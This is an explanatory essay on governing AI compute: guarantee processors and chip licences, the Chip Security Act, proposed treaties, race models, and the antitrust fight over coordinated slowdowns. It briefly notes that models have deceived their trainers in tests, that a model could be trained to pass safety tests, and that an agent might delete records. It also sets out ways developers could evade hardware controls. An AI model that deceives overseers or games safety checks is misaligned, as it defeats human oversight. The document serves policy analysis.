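*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller computer called a guarantee processor. ARIA commissioned the design. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It also holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign statements that others can verify but not forge. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the key. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

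The simplest use of guarantee processors is verification. A large training run uses thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Each guarantee processor attaches to its result a signed receipt for the number of operations used, and the next processor adds its own. At the end, the company can prove that the run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model.

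The processor can also block operations that would break a rule. One such rule requires an operating licence, which is a file, signed by an authority, that permits either general use of the chip or one particular training run. The licence has to expire because the chip's owner controls the cables and could block a "stop" signal from the authority.

### One training run under a licence

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished its filter and wants to train a successor with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a guarantee processor. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, training would take about 59 days.

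1. The company applies to the licensing authority with its training code, the planned number of operations and a list of the chips.
2. Auditors examine the code, the company's security and the previous model's test results, and approve the run.
3. The authority signs a licence that lasts 30 days. It names the chips, the maximum number of operations and a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
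4. Each guarantee processor checks the signature, compares the code with the hash and lets the run begin. The receipts keep a running total.
5. On day 25 the auditors learn that the company hid a failed test of the previous model, and the authority refuses to renew the licence. On day 30, with the run about half finished, the processors block the next step.

The company still has a half-trained model, which it could finish on ordinary chips. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the weights so that only approved devices with guarantee processors can read them.

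A gentler version slows the chips when the licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme that cuts their performance to 1 percent of normal. At that speed, the second half of this run would take nearly eight years.

### What a chip can and cannot check

Hardware can check facts about a computation:

| Claim | How the hardware checks it |
|---|---|
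| The run stayed within its limit | It adds up the operations on the receipts |
| The company used the approved code and data | It compares their hashes with those in the licence |
| The authority gave permission | It verifies the signature |
| The chip is in an approved region | It times the chip's reply to a server at a known place |
| The company trained no other large model on these chips | It accounts for all their working time, including idle hours |

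The location check measures how long a chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up.

A count or signature from the chip doesn't show that the resulting model is aligned. The hardware can run an automated test and sign the score, and researchers have already built a prototype that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. But the developer might have trained the model to do well on that kind of test, and Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem. The chip also can't detect a user's purpose. Searching a hospital's software for weaknesses takes the same computation whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

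A developer could evade even a limit on operation count by training several specialised networks, each below the limit, and sending each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than one large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

The licence therefore shows only that an authority approved the run. If the auditors misjudged the danger, the chips will still allow the run to proceed.

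### Hardware that demands a proof

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a stricter requirement in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their chips would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that can produce a proof on demand that it meets a formal specification. The chips and their operating system would also have to meet formal specifications, and the specifications would become stricter as the risk increased.

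Under this proposal, the chip would check a proof that a program meets the safety requirements, whereas under a licence it checks only that somebody trusted has approved the program. A bribed or careless official therefore could not let a dangerous program through. The proposal relies on AI to write the code and the proofs, or to convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check.

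Like other formal guarantees of a system's behaviour, this one depends on a good specification, so for now it would suit a controller in a biology laboratory better than a general-purpose model. Biology laboratories are among the places Tegmark and Omohundro would protect first.

### What exists so far

Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms found that guarantee processors, on-chip operation counts and hardware licences still needed research and development. It found no prototype of a mechanism that would require several governments to sign off on a training run, and rated the idea speculative.

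Some of the chip features needed for enforcement already exist. Nvidia builds secret keys into its H100 chip at the factory, and the chip checks that its firmware is genuine and counts operations. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and software can access them. The chip's secure mode did not cover work spread across many chips, which every frontier training run requires, though Nvidia had indicated that it would add this coverage in a later generation.

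Ansari cites an estimate that guarantee processors would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. A programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the processors could arrive years too late.

Less ambitious tools are closer to being ready. Cloud providers' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses. In one set of trials, software recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody was trying to disguise the training. Checking chips' locations would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

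Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal or merely periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive.

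The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. One of the other two bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell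 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

None of this makes AI training conditional on safety. The Chip Security Act concerns where a chip is, so a developer in an approved country could train any model on it. But the Act could give companies and officials practice with the kind of checks a licence would need.

### Two proposed agreements

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which AI development would remain legal but supervised. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

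Under the proposal, neither the company nor any single government would make the decision, but the proposal would not solve the problem of showing that a system is safe. Britain's institute, an obvious candidate for the network, has said that its tests cannot certify this. Scholefield and colleagues also found little agreement on thresholds, which ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations in other proposals.

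The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, wants to stop most frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full 15-article draft of the agreement. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

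| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a computing threshold | Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips |
| Requirement | Pass audits of the model, security and governance | Use only approved techniques, stay below 10<sup>24</sup> operations and keep the chips in a monitored facility |
| Judge | A network of AI safety institutes | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse |
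| Consequence | A pause in development | A halt to the run, then possible loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, military action |

The developer's planned run is 200 times larger than the MIRI draft allows, so it would normally be banned whatever an audit found. The draft's safety condition applies to the ban as a whole. Governments might lift the ban once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed on which methods work.

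The threshold of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fits the limits on training because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Countries would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them with cameras and power meters. The agreement could therefore begin before anyone had built a guarantee processor.

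The draft would also ban research into more efficient training. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after eight and a half years anyone could train the equivalent of today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation models without being monitored. The ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers. To verify compliance, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, protected whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

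If one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which makes the formal procedure weakest for the two countries that matter most. A refusal would itself look suspicious, though, and Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep spying on each other.

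Events have also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously help much towards building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let companies keep running old models. METR has since estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. If today's models can speed up research that much, inspectors would also have to find out what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues admit would be more invasive.

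### Tampering and older chips

A chip's owner has physical access to it and can spend months trying to break its protection. Ansari argues that the protection does not need to be perfect. For a company, breaking it only has to cost more than obeying the rule. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat one chip, but it would have to repeat the work on thousands. The rule's supporters mainly need such an attack to leave traces.

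Inspectors could look for those traces by opening a random sample of chips. If a country had altered 1 percent of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of including at least one altered chip. Destroying 300 chips would cost about $9 million at the 2025 price, much less than the cost of a frontier model. Sampling would work less well against a flaw hidden in the design of every chip, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from governments. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and having rival governments watch the factories.

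Millions of existing chips have no guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest using the network cards that connect servers instead, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Scher and colleagues estimate that such changes could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Intelligence agencies can probably spot a site with 10,000 H100s, but one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

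Developers might also connect small sites over the internet to train a model. Start-ups have already used this method to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. Those models were much smaller than frontier models, so the method does not yet defeat a chip-based rule, but it could if it keeps improving.

### Who signs the licences

An authority that can let a licence expire can remotely shut down a company or a whole country's AI industry. A government could use that power against a political opponent or a trade rival. China has little reason to accept chips that Washington can switch off, and Beijing has already denounced the export bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

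Petrie and colleagues would spread the power by requiring signatures from several governments. The effect depends heavily on how many must sign. If any one of five governments could sign, developers would apply to the most lenient. If all five had to sign, each could block every run in the world. Requiring a majority would avoid both problems, but a bloc of three governments could still abuse the power.

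Another protection is a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority can take away. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models that governments had approved in advance. It would be hard to force owners to update these permissions, so a loophole could last as long as the chips. A model approved as safe might also later turn out to be dangerous.

Governments could also use the processors only for verification. The chips would report violations without blocking anything, and nobody would gain a remote off switch. Rival powers would probably accept this version first. But without automatic blocking, the response to a violation would again depend on political will.

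### Countries that stay out

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. This could work for some time, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain, so the arrangement depends on China joining.

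If sanctions failed, the draft would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and they would require the attacker to state its target publicly and stop once the danger had passed. But a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would see the strike as an attack on its territory, and it might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

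Whether members would stay in an agreement depends on how they see the race. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75 percent chance of winning, thought uncoordinated development at least 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe, and did not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. In a rough version of the calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If a government valued winning at three times the existing balance, breaking the agreement would be worth about 2, and the government would have a strong reason to cheat. Faster detection would reduce its chance of winning, but that chance would have to fall below 37 percent before keeping the agreement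 became the better choice.

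## Why developers rarely bind themselves

A company can believe that everyone would be better off waiting and still expect to lose if it waits alone. This explains why companies seldom promise to hold back a model, and why Anthropic gave up its pause rule. The same reasoning could tempt a government to break a treaty.

### A game with two companies

Two companies each have a new model whose safeguards need three more months of work. Each has to choose whether to wait or proceed without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much each company values the outcome, including its share of any danger:

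| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 for A, 3 for B | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| A proceeds | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for A, 2 for B |

If B waits, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by waiting. Proceeding is better for A in both cases, which game theorists call dominance, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

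A penalty for proceeding can reverse this. A penalty of *p* lowers A's payoff from proceeding to 4 − *p* when B waits and 2 − *p* when B proceeds. Waiting gives A 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is better in both once *p* is more than 1. But a company will discount a penalty it may escape. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty must be more than 4 for the expected penalty to be more than 1. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with what a leading company could earn by launching three months early.

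Without a regulator, a company could promise to wait as long as its rival does, but this only works if it can see what the rival is doing. If each company could see the other's choice and respond at once, neither could proceed alone. Both would then wait, because they get 3 each if they both wait and 2 each if they both proceed.

In practice it takes time to notice a violation. If the payoffs are monthly, a rival that breaks the promise gets 4 a month until it is discovered and 2 a month afterwards. With *m* months left in the race and *d* months needed for discovery, its total is 4*d* + 2(*m* − *d*), compared with 3*m* for keeping the promise. The rival gains by breaking the promise when *m* is less than 2*d*. If discovery takes three months, that happens once fewer than six months remain. If auditors can cut discovery to two weeks, it happens only in the last month. Companies that knew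 exactly when the race would end might each plan to cheat slightly before the other, and the agreement could unravel from the end back to the start. Nobody knows when the AI race will end, which makes cooperation somewhat easier.

The result also depends on the payoff of 4 for proceeding alone. If a company thought its own model was dangerous enough to reduce that payoff to 2.5, it would wait whenever it expected its rival to wait, even without a penalty. Clear evidence of danger could therefore have the same effect as a penalty.

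Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem. Karnofsky disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the race to powerful AI is not a coordination problem and that the rest of the industry would not plausibly slow down if Anthropic did.

### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

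In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now riskier in all those cases, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

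*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with *µ*, because cutting corners gives a team less of an advantage when capability varies widely.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 4, these give the following chances of disaster:

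| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in every column. When teams know each other's capability, the leader sacrifices as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up, so a close race is the most dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety. A weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so the risk in the middle row falls slightly from two teams to five when enmity is low. At low values of both *µ* and *e*, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but having no information about capability is always safest.

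Frontier developers are closest to the bottom row. They publish test scores, customers compare their models within days of release, and the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The result differs from the two-company game, in which observation helped, because the teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are but not how careful, and they cannot make agreements. A disclosure rule that revealed a company's progress but not its safeguards could therefore make a race worse.

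The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, companies release new AI systems every few months, and a company in fifth place can still release one that helps someone build a weapon.

### Investors and expensive chips

Frontier developers would be under pressure to proceed even without rivals, because they spend heavily before they earn anything from a model. A $30 billion set of chips with a useful life of five years loses about $16 million in value a day, so leaving it idle for three months would waste about $1.5 billion. A company can reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers with older models, but only if demand for those models is high enough.

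Investors sometimes attach conditions to their funding, and the best-known ones have been commercial. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Few of OpenAI's safety promises have had both a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that such pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. However, investors do not punish every delay. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced that it had postponed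 a training run by at least six weeks. A year-long delay in which rivals took its customers would test investors' tolerance much more.

### Competition with China

An American law could make every American developer wait, so that none would fall behind another by doing so, but it would not bind developers in China. This is a serious objection to a pause long enough for Chinese developers to catch up, but a weak one to a short delay, because an American frontier developer's closest competitor is usually another American company.

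Enmity is probably also greater between the two governments than between the companies. Engineers at one American company might be disappointed if another built the first superhuman AI, but few would consider it a catastrophe. Some officials in Washington and Beijing might consider the other country's success nearly catastrophic. In the Armstrong model, when two teams know each other's capability, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 12 to 23 percent.

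Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. But the assessment mostly concerns political content and other harmful output, and it does not cover internal deployment. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was among the sixteen companies that promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Its promise has the same weaknesses as the American ones, and outsiders have even less access to check whether the company is keeping it.

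Some safety conditions could help the United States keep its lead. If someone steals the weights of a company's better model, the company loses its advantage at once. Requiring stronger security before training could delay the model by weeks but protect the lead for much longer. The China argument is therefore strongest against conditions that only delay development.

### Unclear thresholds

A company that wants to bind itself has to decide in advance what should trigger the commitment. Karnofsky argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it has predicted badly. In the second case, staff may also follow the letter of the rule while ignoring its purpose.

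Even the people carrying out a requirement can be unclear about what it means, as happened with Anthropic's level 3 security standard. According to Karnofsky, some staff believed that the standard had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others had a lower target in mind. The company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower target without these limits, and worries that the focus on weights led it to neglect duller security work.

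People also revise their thresholds as models approach them. In 2020, a model that deceived its trainers in tests might have seemed like a good reason to stop. Researchers have since seen models do this, and developers have continued building them while arguing about how much it matters.

### Between low risk and proven danger

Even when a threshold is clear, a company may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. In a hypothetical laboratory trial, 50 novices use a new model and another 50 use only a search engine. Five people in the first group complete the dangerous task, compared with two in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the model could also make success several times as likely. The company therefore cannot use the trial to show that the risk is low, nor can its critics use it to show that the risk is high.

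Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line". The line would have had to come early enough to keep companies from creating serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive, which left the company between those two points, and Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time there. A company that paused alone during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and governments might take its next warning less seriously.

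This is a good argument against relying on a company to pause alone, but a weaker one against safety conditions in general, because a licence can put the burden of proof on every developer at once. A company has little reason to accept that burden voluntarily when its rivals do not.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Competitors that agree to wait together risk breaking antitrust law, even though such an agreement is what would help them in the two-company game. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that waits on its own does not break antitrust law.

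On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under this section in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they rely almost entirely on public statements, in this order:

1. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination across the industry. The plaintiffs treat this as an offer.
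2. The same day Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
3. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption.
4. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

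In the essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs use this request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. A company that asks publicly whether cooperation is legal may therefore weaken its own position.

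The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for the best models and steady improvements, so they get less for the same price if progress slows. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains that they call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" but concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared. They want an injunction and triple damages. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month for a year and a court valued the loss at 5 percent, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. A company could owe far more in damages for agreeing with its rivals to be careful than in state fines for breaking its own safety framework.

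The case is at an early stage. In early October the court had not certified a class, and the companies' responses were due mid-month. According to Levine, the first case conference is on 23 December.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that an agreement exists. Executives who say they agree that AI should slow down have not necessarily agreed on what any of them will do, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than similar behaviour. Lehane's confirmation of joint work is better evidence for the plaintiffs, although the companies could have been working on shared tests rather than a slowdown. If the court finds an agreement to slow down, the companies may struggle to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society, which had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger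 the public.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

### Whether to grant an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for safety cooperation but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to industries that had used safety as a pretext for standards that kept out competitors. Another thought the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and that the 1978 ruling might not allow it. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead of leaving safety to agreements between companies. The Chamber did not name the experts, and its summary does not report how many held each view.

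The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports the personal view of Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Ferguson argued that new rules could keep out challengers while an exemption let the established companies cooperate. A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also reject the exemption as a ruse, but propose a structure for safety talks. Congress has been more open to the idea. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier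 in the year.

Supporters of clearer rules worry that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation. Felstead argues that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when the benefits are clear. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They are now preparing an update, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

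Some companies may be overestimating the antitrust risk. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Unlike an agreement to delay a product, sharing a test or a warning about a security flaw does not restrict what either company sells.

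Guidance would help less with agreements to delay. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers from suing. The option most of the Chamber's experts preferred would therefore not have protected the companies from the *Buist* lawsuit. A law requiring every developer to wait would protect developers better, because they would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with each other.

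### How well companies keep their promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test systems before release and protect unreleased model weights. For a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

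The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measured only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the scores for securing model weights probably understate what they do. The sixteen also included software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose work differs greatly from a frontier developer's. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot verify the promises than that companies ignore them. But in the two-company game, a promise helps little if the rival cannot verify it.

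The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

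These grades combine judgements about safety and openness, and many indicators concern things the companies never promised. The institute also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. The index is useful for comparing companies, but a C+ does not show what share of its commitments a company kept.

Promises with a number are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The promise specified a quantity, but no outside party was responsible for judging whether OpenAI kept it, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

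### Why companies restrain themselves at all

Companies do sometimes accept losses to be careful, and a damaged reputation can act as the penalty needed in the two-company game. If breaking a promise lowers a company's payoff by more than 1, through lost staff, customers or legal protection, the company is better off keeping the promise even if its rival does not.

Recruitment is probably the strongest of these motives, because a small number of researchers can work at almost any frontier developer. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that was supposed to receive the computing power, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. Amodei credits Anthropic's reputation for responsible conduct with attracting many of its employees. But after Anthropic dropped the pause rule, its reputation remained good enough for the company to keep growing, which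 suggests that breaking one expectation may do a developer only limited harm.

Customers give developers a reason to prevent mainly the harms that would affect those customers. A bank has good reason to avoid an AI agent that deletes records or breaks into other companies' systems, but much less commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, since most of the victims would not be the bank's customers. Liability covers more of these harms because people outside the contract can sue, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed the company's value.

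A company may also restrain itself to influence future law. Karnofsky says that one purpose of the first safety frameworks was to try out measures that governments could later require, and several governments have since made frameworks compulsory. A company can gain from this even if it loses money at first. In the two-company game, a company that waits alone gets 1 instead of 2, while a law that makes both wait gives it 3 instead of 2. For a law that would last 20 rounds, waiting alone for one round is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the law by more than 5 percentage points. A company that already meets the standard also has to change less than its rivals when the law arrives, which is one reason for Ferguson's suspicion.

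Promises can also help a company organise itself. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its weapons safeguards as hard to defeat without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy. Different teams had to build the classifiers, run them cheaply, handle complaints about false alarms, judge requests for exemptions and persuade other companies that host the models to use the same protections. The policy gave these teams a shared goal and someone with authority to coordinate them. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but the example shows that a voluntary promise can change what a company does when the goal is demanding but achievable.

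For Level 4, however, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the security target in time without a long pause or something close to one. The options seemed to be desperate projects that would probably fail or gradual improvements that would miss the target. Once the target looked impossible, it no longer gave the staff much direction.

### When restraint is worth its risks

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety depends partly on the ability to hold back AI capabilities when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but rejects all slowdowns, is in effect saying "our plan is to die" in the cases where one is needed.

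That is a strong argument for having the option to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", but it does not show that slowing down would always be wise. Carlsmith mainly worries that international restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, and that careful countries could weaken their position relative to authoritarian governments. A badly timed slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. And if chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ends, giving society less time to adapt.

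The design of the restraint affects how large these risks are. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", in which an authority allows the next step once it is safe enough. A halt is easier to set up, but it leaves open how development should resume. Green-lighting sets a condition for resuming, but international assessors might need to see algorithms and other secrets that countries do not want to share. If a halt is imperfectly enforced, governments may have to agree on terms for resuming quickly, because secret research on algorithms would make any uncontrolled chips more powerful over time.

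Carlsmith's concerns suggest that a slowdown is easiest to justify when there is strong evidence that the next step is dangerous, researchers have a realistic plan for using the extra time, and rivals either slow down too or are too far behind to catch up. Strong evidence of danger is hard to get in the grey zone, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. Preparing to slow down requires much less evidence. A company can log its chip use, rehearse stopping a training run, and agree with auditors on what they would need to see before it resumed. These steps give rivals little advantage, so a company can start without a promise from anyone else.
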